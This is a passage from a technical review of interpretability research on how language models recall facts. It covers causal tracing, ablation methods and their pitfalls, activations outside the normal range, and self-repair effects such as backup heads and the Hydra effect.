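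Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and about the subject later, regardless of which appears first in the prompt. As Geva and colleagues note, blocking a connection does not remove information that has already passed through it in earlier layers, so these figures may understate how much the model relies on that connection.

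They then examined the subject's vector before the transfer. At each layer, they multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, took the 50 highest-ranked tokens and counted how many occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose to nearly 50 percent in the upper layers. The average of the subject's token embeddings gave a share of 4.1 percent in GPT-2 XL and 11.5 percent in GPT-J.

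This increase, which they call enrichment, depended mainly on the early MLP layers. Setting ten consecutive early MLP outputs to zero at the last subject token reduced the share of related tokens in GPT-2 XL by about 88 percent. Doing the same to the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 percent.

They studied the last stage, the extraction of the right attribute from the subject's vector, by looking at what each attention layer added at the last position. They counted an extraction when this output, read by itself, ranked the model's eventual answer first. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer extracted the answer on 68.2 percent of prompts, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP layers. The attention figure fell to 30.2 percent when the last position could not attend to the subject. It also fell, by up to half, when the attention layers received the subject's vectors from an early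 layer instead of the enriched ones.

### Which stage stores the fact

The transfer of the relation is the clearest case of the model moving information. The words "is in the city of" determine what kind of answer the model needs, but give no information about where the tower is. The tokens other than the subject also need little processing before the heads can use them. The heads extracted the answer on only 5 percent of prompts when they received these tokens' bare embeddings, but on 59 percent when they received the vectors from after the first layer.

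Enrichment is the most natural candidate for storage. The words "Iron Man" don't indicate that Marvel publishes the character, so the model's weights have to supply this fact, and zeroing the early MLP layers removes most of the related words. But the score counts all related words equally, including "suit" and "armor" as well as "Marvel", so a high score does not show that the MLP layers supplied the particular attribute needed to complete the prompt.

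The requested attribute was often not prominent in the subject's vector. When an attention layer extracted the answer, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, out of some 50,000 tokens. The vector may have contained the attribute in a form that the attention head's matrices could read but the unembedding matrix could not, which would be an example of the private codes described earlier. Alternatively, the vector may have only identified the subject, and the head's weights supplied the attribute.

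Geva and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. They multiplied the embeddings of the subject's tokens by the value and output matrices of individual heads and checked whether the answer was among the ten highest-ranked tokens. For 30.2 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, at least one head passed this test. In GPT-2 XL, the subject-to-answer mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly between layers 24 and 45, and the most frequent heads encoded hundreds each.

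The test is only an approximation, because in a real run a head reads an enriched vector rather than a bare embedding. It also wrongly passes a head that only copies tokens if the subject's name contains the answer. For most extractions, no head passed, which may mean that the MLP layers had supplied the attribute or that the test missed the mapping.

The evidence therefore supports recall by several components better than storage in a single place. The early and middle MLP layers supply much of the information about the subject, and some attention heads seem to supply part of the association between subject and answer as well as moving information. If an MLP layer produces an output that only certain heads can convert into "Paris", the MLP and head weights store the fact jointly, and ablating either would lose it.

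### GPT, Llama and Qwen

Meng and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion. Both models showed the early site and a large role for MLP layers there, but attention in the first layers mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that the attention weights might store more of the facts in these models, or that the models might have to combine the words of a name within only one or two layers because they have fewer layers overall.

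*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) also reports a very small replication, in which causal tracing on a two-layer model with synthetic facts gave the first MLP layer a higher average score than the second over 100 prompts.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tracing 100 facts in each of 17 models. The GPT and Llama models mostly showed the familiar peak in the early MLP layers. In Alibaba's Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, restoring the *attention* outputs of early layers at the last subject token had a large effect. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, this effect was heavily concentrated in one layer.

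Severing produced a different result. Choe and colleagues selected the attention and MLP layers with the most concentrated effects, set their outputs back to the corrupted values, and measured how much of the restoration effect disappeared.

| Model | Loss of effect with attention severed | Loss of effect with MLP severed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
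| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on its MLP layers about as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates the role of attention, because information can get around a blocked attention layer. They trust a third experiment more, in which they zeroed the outputs of five adjacent layers and counted the subject-related words that remained. Zeroing the early attention layers greatly reduced this count in the Qwen and DeepSeek models shown in the table, and they conclude that these models store a substantial part of their facts in those layers.

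That conclusion goes further than the results require. Suppose the early attention layers gather the parts of a name and the MLP layers then look up the facts about it. Restoring the attention output would bring back the answer, because the intact MLP layers could then look up the facts. Zeroing attention would remove the related words, because the MLP layers would receive an incomplete name. Severing attention would have little effect, because the other subject tokens are still corrupted in that test.

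One of their follow-up experiments suggests that this reading is at best incomplete. They repeated the tracing with single-token subjects, which have no parts of a name to gather, and Qwen's early attention layers still had a stronger effect than GPT's. These heads may convert the token's own vector into a form that the MLP layers can use, or they may hold some of the facts, but tracing cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

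The pattern doesn't follow model families exactly. Early attention also mattered in GPT-2 Large, and zeroing layers suggested that attention mattered in a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Choe and colleagues compared MLP width, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, but none of these predicted which kind of layer would dominate. They also found no clear attention effect in some models with few layers, such as GPT-2 Small and Medium, so having few layers does not seem to explain the effect.

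### Models that read in both directions

In an ordinary language model, "Tower" is the first position that can attend to the whole name "Eiffel Tower", so the peak at the last subject token might result from processing text from left to right. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text, can be used to test this because each position can attend in both directions, so "Eiffel" can attend to "Tower" too.

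*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compares two masked diffusion models with ordinary models of similar size. It pairs LLaDA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and Dream with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In all four models, the early effect peaked at the last subject token and came mainly from the early-to-middle MLP layers. Qwen and Dream also had a smaller effect in early attention layers. This disagrees with the ranking that Choe and colleagues propose for Qwen, but less than it might seem, since Choe and colleagues' traces of other Qwen models also showed contributions from both attention and MLP layers.

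The peaks were weaker in the diffusion models. This could have been partly because these models were less confident in their answers, so Park and Jo compared facts to which both models in a pair gave a similar probability. LLaDA's peak was still 18 to 57 percent as high as Llama's, and Dream's was 41 to 72 percent as high as Qwen's. They infer that recall is more distributed in the diffusion models.

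LLaDA's peak at the last subject token is better evidence than Dream's that the location does not depend on left-to-right reading, because LLaDA was trained from scratch. Dream's training started from Qwen's weights, so it may have inherited the location. However, LLaDA's effect was the weakest of the four, and in DiffuGPT, one of the additional models that Park and Jo tested, the peak was at the first subject token.

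As a check, they set MLP outputs to zero in ten-layer windows and ranked the windows by how much this degraded the answer. The rank correlation with causal tracing was 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream, so restoring and removing MLP outputs identify the same region. Both methods used ten-layer windows, though, so their agreement does not narrow the region further.

### Layers made of many experts

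Many recent language models replace the single MLP in a layer with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. In these mixture-of-experts models, researchers can ask whether a successful restoration depends on a particular expert.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen3 model and Mixtral in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. The router selects eight of 128 experts per layer in the Qwen3 model and two of eight in Mixtral. They added noise to the subject and measured the difference between the logits of the correct answer and a chosen wrong one. For each model, they used 128 facts to select a layer and an expert, and another 128 to test the selection.

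In Qwen3, restoring the whole expert block of layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90 on the test facts. Restoring the contribution of expert 69 alone raised it by 0.46, which is 51 percent as much and 0.40 more than the average for other active experts in the layer. Using a vector from a different fact had almost no effect, so the content of the restored vector mattered. But the same expert was active on 116 of the 128 test facts, so it is not reserved for one fact. Restoring it also never made the correct answer the model's first choice.

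Mixtral gave a different result. Restoring the whole block of layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.46, but the selected expert contributed only 0.10, less than the average for the other active expert. Restoring the pair of experts that the router had chosen worked better than restoring other pairs, by 0.30 on average. The effect was specific to the pair rather than to the selected expert, so tracing only whole layers would have made the two models seem to be organized more similarly than they are.

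Lu and colleagues changed activations only at the last position of the prompt, and they state that the resulting effects do not identify where knowledge is stored. Their results concern the late site, where the model assembles its answer. At the last subject token, where Meng and colleagues located the recall of facts, the experts may divide the work differently.

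## What replaces the removed part, and how that changes the result

Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject, while Geva and colleagues set the outputs of whole layers to zero. The choice of replacement can change the result because the next layer always receives some vector from the residual stream, and a vector unlike those it received in training can do harm of its own. Even leaving a component's term out of the sum is a replacement, since it has the same effect as making the component write the zero vector.

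*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which a replacement can harm the model's predictions. *Deletion* is the loss of information that the component supplied about the prompt. *Spoofing* is the effect of misleading information in the replacement. This information may make the model treat the Eiffel Tower as the Colosseum, or it may conflict with what other components write, so that later layers produce activations that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion is evidence about what the component contributed.

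### What each replacement tests

| Replacement | What later layers receive | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | The zero vector | What if the component wrote nothing? |
| Mean | The component's average output over a set of prompts | What if it wrote the same typical vector on every prompt? |
| Resample | Its output on a randomly drawn prompt | What if it had processed some other prompt? |
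| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched prompt, for instance about the Colosseum | What if it had processed this prompt with a different landmark? |
| Optimal | The constant that harms the predictions least | How well could the rest of the model do if this component revealed nothing about the prompt? |

Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the replacement is independent of the prompt. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total. Counterfactual ablation isn't, because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original. Adding noise is also a partial ablation, because the noisy vector still contains some information about the original vector.

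Suppose a component outputs a single number, which is 11 on prompts about the Eiffel Tower and 9 on prompts about the Colosseum. Later layers use this number, $c$, to give "Paris" a lead of $3(c-10)$ logits over "Rome". These are the only possible answers, and the two landmarks occur equally often. The loss in the table is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's probabilities are from the intact model's.

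| Replacement | Value of $c$ | Lead of "Paris", tower prompt | Lead of "Paris", Colosseum prompt | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11 or 9 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −30 | −30 | 14.8 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Resample | 11 or 9 at random | 3 or −3 | 3 or −3 | 1.36 |
| Optimal | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Mean ablation removes only the variation, so the model can no longer tell the two landmarks apart and gives each city a probability of one half. Zeroing also removes the constant 10, which has nothing to do with either landmark, and this accounts for nearly all of the damage. It even produces a misleading selective loss, because the model now answers "Rome" to everything. The tower's city seems to have been in the component and the Colosseum's seems not to have been, although the component distinguished the two in the same way. (A real network would probably not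 respond linearly so far from its usual inputs, which makes the result of zeroing harder still to predict.)

Replacing the removed part with a resampled value does more harm than replacing it with the mean, although neither gives the model any information about the prompt. The resampled value is right half of the time by chance, but otherwise it makes the model assign a high probability to the wrong city.

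The mean isn't always so harmless. Suppose the component writes 9 for London, 10 for Rome and 11 for Paris, and the later layers respond to each value separately. The average is 10, the value for Rome, so mean ablation would make the model answer "Rome" on every prompt. Li and Janson note that the mean is the best constant if the rest of the model responds linearly to the component and the loss is a squared distance. Neither condition usually holds in a language model.

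Training the network with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, would make zeroing a fairer test because the network would have been trained with zeroed activations. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages the network to spread the same computation over many components. Its facts would therefore probably be harder to localize.

### Noise or another landmark

Causal tracing raises the same problem at the input, where the experimenter has to choose how to corrupt the subject. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) used GPT-2 XL to compare adding noise to the subject's embeddings, as Meng and colleagues had done, with swapping the subject for a similar one of the same length in tokens. For the swaps, they built 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city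 of". Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. The model gave the correct answers an average probability of 49 percent.

They then restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token, five adjacent layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, much as Meng and colleagues had found, but this peak was barely visible with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise, and the gap appeared in both probabilities and logit differences (here, the logit of the right answer minus that of the swapped prompt's answer).

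The gap may arise partly because the two methods remove different information. The temple prompt still identifies the subject as a landmark, whereas strong noise can hide even that. Restoring MLP outputs after noise may therefore restore both the subject's type and its identity. After a swap, the restored layers only need to supply what distinguishes the tower from the temple, but they must also outweigh the rest of the network, which now supports "Kyoto". If this explanation is right, the swapped prompts are the better test of where the model gets "Paris" in particular, and the case for the middle MLP layers is weaker than the original peak suggests.

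Zhang and Nanda suspected another cause, that noise disrupts mechanisms unrelated to the missing information. Their evidence comes from the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. On ordinary prompts, the heads that copy the right name give it 0.58 of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda swapped one name for the other, the heads kept this pattern with the names reversed. When they instead added noise to the repeated name, the heads gave 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other.

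They also restored the outputs of earlier heads that determine where these heads attend. After a swap, this fully restored the preference for the right name, with a normalized logit difference of 1.04, where 1 means complete recovery. After noise, the normalized logit difference reached only 0.49, so an experimenter who used noise would have underestimated the earlier heads' importance.

Noise doesn't always exaggerate localization. In arithmetic problems given to GPT-J, swapping the numbers produced sharper MLP peaks than noise for addition and subtraction, by a factor of up to four, while the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping where possible, because the corrupted prompt is then an ordinary one, and suggest noise where no suitable partner prompt exists. They don't call the results from noise illusory. Partner prompts are easy to find for facts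 about landmarks. They are harder to find when the change is to remove the word "not" from a sentence, because every later token then moves by one position.

### The metric and the size of the window

The choice of metric affected which tokens looked important. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every position and compared the summed effect at the last subject token with the summed effect at the middle subject tokens:

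| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token had by far the largest effect when effects were measured in probabilities. When they were measured in logit differences, its lead was small after a swap, and the middle tokens had a larger effect after noise. The special role of the last subject token in causal tracing therefore depends partly on measuring effects in probabilities.

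Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. On the name-completion task, two heads in GPT-2 small normally lower the score of the right name. In one experiment, swapping a name left the right answer with a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, here a fall of about 0.027. One of the two heads missed this threshold. When all the names were replaced with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither head was detected. Measuring the logit difference, which has no lower limit, still detected both.

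The third choice Zhang and Nanda examined was the window, the set of adjacent layers restored together. When they restored single MLP layers at the last subject token, the effect had only a weak peak in the middle of GPT-2 XL. They added up these single-layer effects over 3, 5 or 10 adjacent layers and compared the sums with the effect of restoring the same layers together. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured probabilities, as in the original method, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peak of the sums. In the earlier notation, the layers have a positive interaction. Zhang and Nanda therefore advise starting with single layers and reading a window's result as the joint effect of all its layers.

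### The constant that does the least harm

Li and Janson's own method avoids having to choose between zero, the mean and a random sample. They ask how well the model could have done without any information from a component, and search for the constant output that comes closest to the intact model's predictions:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\bigr)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the prediction of the intact model on prompt $x$, $M_A(x,a)$ is its prediction when component $A$ outputs $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, usually the same divergence as in the example. There is no formula for $a^{*}$, so the method starts from the mean output and improves it with gradient descent.

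No total ablation has a lower average loss than replacing the part with the optimal constant. If the replacement is random but independent of the prompt, its expected loss is a weighted average of the losses from the constants it might take, so it can't be lower than the smallest of those losses. The optimal constant carries no more information about the prompt than zero or a random sample does, so Li and Janson attribute any additional loss from those replacements entirely to spoofing.

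Zeroing, resampling and mean ablation added much more loss than optimal ablation when applied to single attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11 percent of the loss under zeroing, 18 percent of that under resampling and 33 percent of that under mean ablation. It was 89 percent of the loss from swapping in activations from a matched prompt with different names, so that swap added little extra loss.

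The methods also ranked the components differently. The rank correlation with the results from matched prompts was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zeroing. Zeroing is therefore unreliable even for identifying which components matter most, at least on this task. Much of the factual-recall work that relies on zeroing would be easier to interpret if it also tested a second replacement.

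For causal tracing, Li and Janson replaced the subject's token embeddings with an optimized constant instead of adding noise. They tested GPT-2 XL on facts from Meng and colleagues and similar prompts from a later study, using 60 percent of the data to find the constants and the rest to measure the effects. The correct answer's probability averaged 30.6 percent in the intact model, 12.3 percent with noise and 8.7 percent with the constant. They report each effect as the share of the lost probability that came back.

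| Restored attention outputs at the last prompt token | Noise | Optimal constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most effective window of five layers | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Average for windows centred on layers 15 to 23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

Most components seemed to help a little with noise, but with the constant, a few had large effects and most had almost none. The most effective window covered layers 30 to 34. Layers 30, 32 and 34 each restored more than 8 percent on their own, so seeing an effect no longer required a wide window.

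Li and Janson chose a separate constant for each restored component to make the restored run as accurate as possible, which tends to favour high scores. The low scores, including the near absence of an effect around layers 15 to 23, are therefore more convincing than the high ones. But these attention layers act at the last token, so the result doesn't imply that a few components store the fact.

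Their results make the location within the subject less precise. They restored windows of five MLP layers at all the subject's tokens or only at the last one. With noise, the highest effect was 33.8 percent for all the tokens and 19.3 percent for the last one, so the last token alone produced more than half of the joint effect. With the constant, the figures were 35.2 and 11.1 percent, so the last token produced less than a third. Like the logit differences of Zhang and Nanda, this suggests that the earlier subject tokens matter more than the original experiment indicated.

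### Whether the constant can supply the answer

An optimized constant can contain useful information, even though it is the same for every prompt. In the extreme case, the experimenter optimizes it for a single prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The best constant is then the component's normal output on that prompt, and the ablation causes no loss, whatever the component stores. In a dataset where most answers are French cities, the constant could still make French cities more likely as answers. Optimal ablation therefore measures only information that varies across the dataset, so the prompts have to cover many different answers. The mean has the same weakness, but it is not tuned to exploit what the prompts have in common.

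The constant might also activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson concede this, but they think a model is unlikely to contain many such mechanisms if the task is complex. They also tested this with circuits, which are small sets of connections that are supposed to perform a task alone. If constants could compensate for any missing part, a random circuit should do nearly as well as a selected one once optimized constants replace everything outside it. On the name-completion task, random circuits had an average loss of 2.72, compared with 0.18 for the selected circuit. On the task of completing a later year, the losses were 0.90 and 0.03.

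The check rules out the crudest form of the objection, since the constants clearly can't make an arbitrary part of the network perform the task. It doesn't establish that the selected circuit works in the same way as it does in the intact model, because an optimized constant could still push it into a different way of reaching the same answer. (To save time, Li and Janson also tuned the constants in this comparison for only 200 steps instead of 10,000, though a smaller test suggested that random circuits would gain little from more.)

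I would use optimal ablation mainly to check claims of importance. If the model still recalls "Paris" when a suitable constant replaces a component's output, then losing "Paris" when that output is set to zero is poor evidence that the component stored the city. If recall fails even with the best constant, spoofing is a less likely explanation, although Li and Janson note that some components may have no neutral value.

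### Activations outside the normal range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that even when each replacement value is one the network produces by itself, the combination may not be. Suppose that two neurons' joint activations always lie within a circle of radius $r$ around some centre. One prompt puts them at $(r, 0)$ relative to the centre and another at $(0, r)$. Taking the first neuron's value from the first prompt and the second's from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt2$ from the centre and so outside the circle. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the neurons' axes.

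They also measured this divergence in three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and swapping coordinates that Distributed Alignment Search has learned. In each case, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

This doesn't invalidate the methods. If $Wv = 0$ for the next weight matrix $W$ and a direction $v$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$, so adding $v$ does no harm at that step. Grant and colleagues call divergence *pernicious* if it activates pathways that the model doesn't normally use, or changes behaviour in ways that the experimenter's test would miss. Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. Li and Janson similarly argue that nearly every change to an internal component creates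 a combination that never occurs naturally, so the useful question is how later layers respond to it.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether one can recognize the pernicious cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each pathway consisted of units that compute

$$\text{ReLU}(u\cdot x - b),$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP layer, $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ is slightly larger than $u\cdot x$ on any of the test prompts. The units were therefore silent on all these prompts, but an intervention could push $u\cdot x$ above $b$ and switch them on. By removing the pathways again, Liu and Chen could tell exactly which interventions had depended on them. The tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she", not recalling facts.

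Distance from normal activations was a poor way to detect misleading interventions. Liu and Chen measured how often an intervention that had succeeded through a planted pathway scored as less natural than one that had succeeded properly, where chance would give 0.5. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and a related measure gave between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading interventions tended to look more natural than the others. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on either task.

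A test of the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen repeated each intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The scores were 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. More elaborate versions of the test helped in some of these cases, but not reliably.

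Optimized interventions were especially likely to use the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained Distributed Alignment Search on models that contained the more visible kind of pathway, between 81 and 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. This makes the worry about optimal ablation more serious, but it isn't direct evidence against that method, because the search transfers information from another prompt, while optimal ablation inserts one constant for all prompts. Liu and Chen had also planted the pathways deliberately, and a model without planted pathways may not contain any.

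In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30 percent for "is" and "are" when the search excluded the directions that carry the real signal and was applied at the last token. Such pathways may therefore exist in ordinary models, though this search was designed to find them. The check can also miss pathways whose neurons all stay within their normal range.

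These experiments concern interventions that successfully change the answer, whereas ablation studies infer where a fact is stored from the model's failure to recall it. The test could be adapted by ablating a component and then keeping later neurons within the ranges they have on ordinary factual prompts. If the model then answered "Paris" again, the failure was probably due to unusual activity in later layers rather than the loss of the component's information. The ranges would have to come from prompts with many different answers, because ranges taken only from prompts about Paris could push the model toward that answer.

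## Backup routes that hide a component's role

Ablation can also make a component seem less important than it is. If another part of the network compensates for the missing component, the model still answers "Paris", and the experimenter may wrongly dismiss the component that supplied the answer in the normal run.

### Heads that take over from other heads

The first well-documented case comes from a task in which GPT-2 small should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task, called indirect object identification, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, working backwards from the output to find the attention heads responsible for the answer. Three of these heads, the *name movers*, attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy the name to the output.

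Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5 percent, because other heads now copied the name. They selected the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the removal and called them *backup name movers*.

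Before the removal, four of these eight heads closely resembled name movers, and two attended equally to both names and copied both. One mostly copied the first "John", and one copied the second, apparently because it tracks the subjects of clauses.

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by measuring direct effects. If they had judged the group by its total effect, the 5 percent loss would have suggested that it hardly mattered.

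They doubted that training would produce exact duplicates, and suggested that heads are more likely to look redundant when the test covers only a narrow kind of sentence. Rushing and Nanda (2024) later supported this in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, reporting that on more varied text the backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary runs too. When the backup heads received the residual stream that the name movers normally read, they also began to copy the name. The label "backup" therefore describes only what these heads do on one task.

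Rushing and Nanda suggest that the earlier and later heads both respond to a signal in the residual stream that a name still has to be copied. In their account, the earlier heads copy the name and also mark it as copied, so the later heads stay inactive unless the earlier ones are missing. One head in GPT-2 medium fits this idea, since its contribution shrank when they added three times its own output to its input. But they also mention heads that don't seem to have any backup, such as those that attend to the previous token, so this mechanism can't apply to every part of the network.

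### The Hydra effect on factual prompts

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in factual recall. They used Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind, and 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test model editing. In a typical prompt, the model has to name the sport Honus Wagner played.

One study compared each attention and MLP layer's direct and total effects on the top answer's logit at the last token. It measured the total effect by replacing the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers.

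To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. In one example, after they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

The late MLP layers also responded, but differently. In the intact model, many of them lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lower it more when attention has raised it more. With the attention layer ablated, they lowered it less.

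McGrath and colleagues added up these later changes to get the total compensation. When a middle layer was ablated, the compensation restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. If a layer contributed 2 to the logit of "Paris", for example, removing it would lower that logit by only about 0.6. The direct effect predicted the compensation best at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92 percent of the variance. Almost all of the compensation for ablating that layer came from MLP layers lowering the answer's logit less than usual. Attention layers that took over accounted for more of the compensation when the ablated layer was earlier.

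Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backup behaviour, because training with random failures favours networks that still work when parts are missing. Chinchilla 7B shows the behaviour even though DeepMind trained it without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, although it could still strengthen the behaviour. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components and so favours robustness in the same way, but they did not test this.

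### Self-repair in single heads

Ablating a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed single heads from models of several families and sizes, using general text of the kind the models had seen in training. They defined self-repair as the part of the head's lost direct effect that doesn't show up in the final logit:

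$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Each head's self-repair was averaged over the 2 percent of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of all the models tested showed self-repair, though it was usually incomplete.

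The effects varied widely around the averages. Removing the same head could lower the correct token's logit by the head's full direct effect on one token, barely change it on another, and sometimes raise it. For some heads, direct effect and total effect had no clear relation. An experimenter therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every ablation effect by a fixed factor.

### A change of scale

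Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. Attention and the MLP run in parallel in this model, so no head or MLP layer comes after those heads. The only later step is the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by its size. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the vector. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges all the remaining contributions.

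For a head in the last layer of such a model, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the normalization factor before the ablation and $\sigma'$ the factor after it. Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 14, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by only 0.23, and the self-repair is 0.27, more than half of what the head contributed.

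But rescaling also raises the logits of other likely answers. If "Rome" has a logit of 11 and the head doesn't affect it directly, rescaling raises it to 11.22. "Paris" led "Rome" by 3 before the ablation. After the ablation, it leads by 2.55 with rescaling and would lead by 2.5 without it, so rescaling restores only a tenth of the lost lead. Part of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured in single logits would therefore not appear in logit differences.

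They examined one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M more closely. The ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ was above 1 on 91 percent of the selected tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99 percent when they used its mean output, and 100 percent when they used zero. For another head in that layer, zeroing the output could raise the logit of the correct token.

It is hard to say how much self-repair comes from rescaling. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, after limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100 percent. Elsewhere, they give 30 percent as an upper figure for rescaling's share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. They offer the estimate as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

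### The loss of a suppressing signal

A third mechanism is a partial form of the erasure in the earlier toy model, and it needs neither a backup nor a change of scale. If one component adds $x$ to the logit of "Paris" and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. By the definition above, this counts as $0.7x$ of self-repair, although no other component has taken over the first one's role. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure*, and the late MLP layers of Chinchilla 7B also behaved this way.

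"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" traces part of the compensation for an ablated head to individual neurons. When one head of Llama-7B was ablated, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of the cases examined. The neurons responsible differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 percent of the tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and these changes largely cancelled out.

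*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that layers in five of seven model families also partly cancel each other's output in ordinary runs. Neighbouring layers often added partly opposite vectors to the residual stream, with an average cosine of about −0.2, whereas layers further apart mostly added unrelated or similar ones.

To check whether the second layer responds to the first, they varied how much of the first layer's output the second one received, from none to twice the normal amount. As this amount increased, the second layer's output opposed the first layer's more strongly, almost linearly. They also approximated the second layer by a linear function to see how it treats the fifty directions in which the first layer's output was strongest, which together accounted for only a little over 15 percent of that output's variance. The second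 layer cancelled some of these directions almost completely and reinforced others by about half. Removing a part of a layer's output that the next layer would have cancelled makes almost no difference to the final answer.

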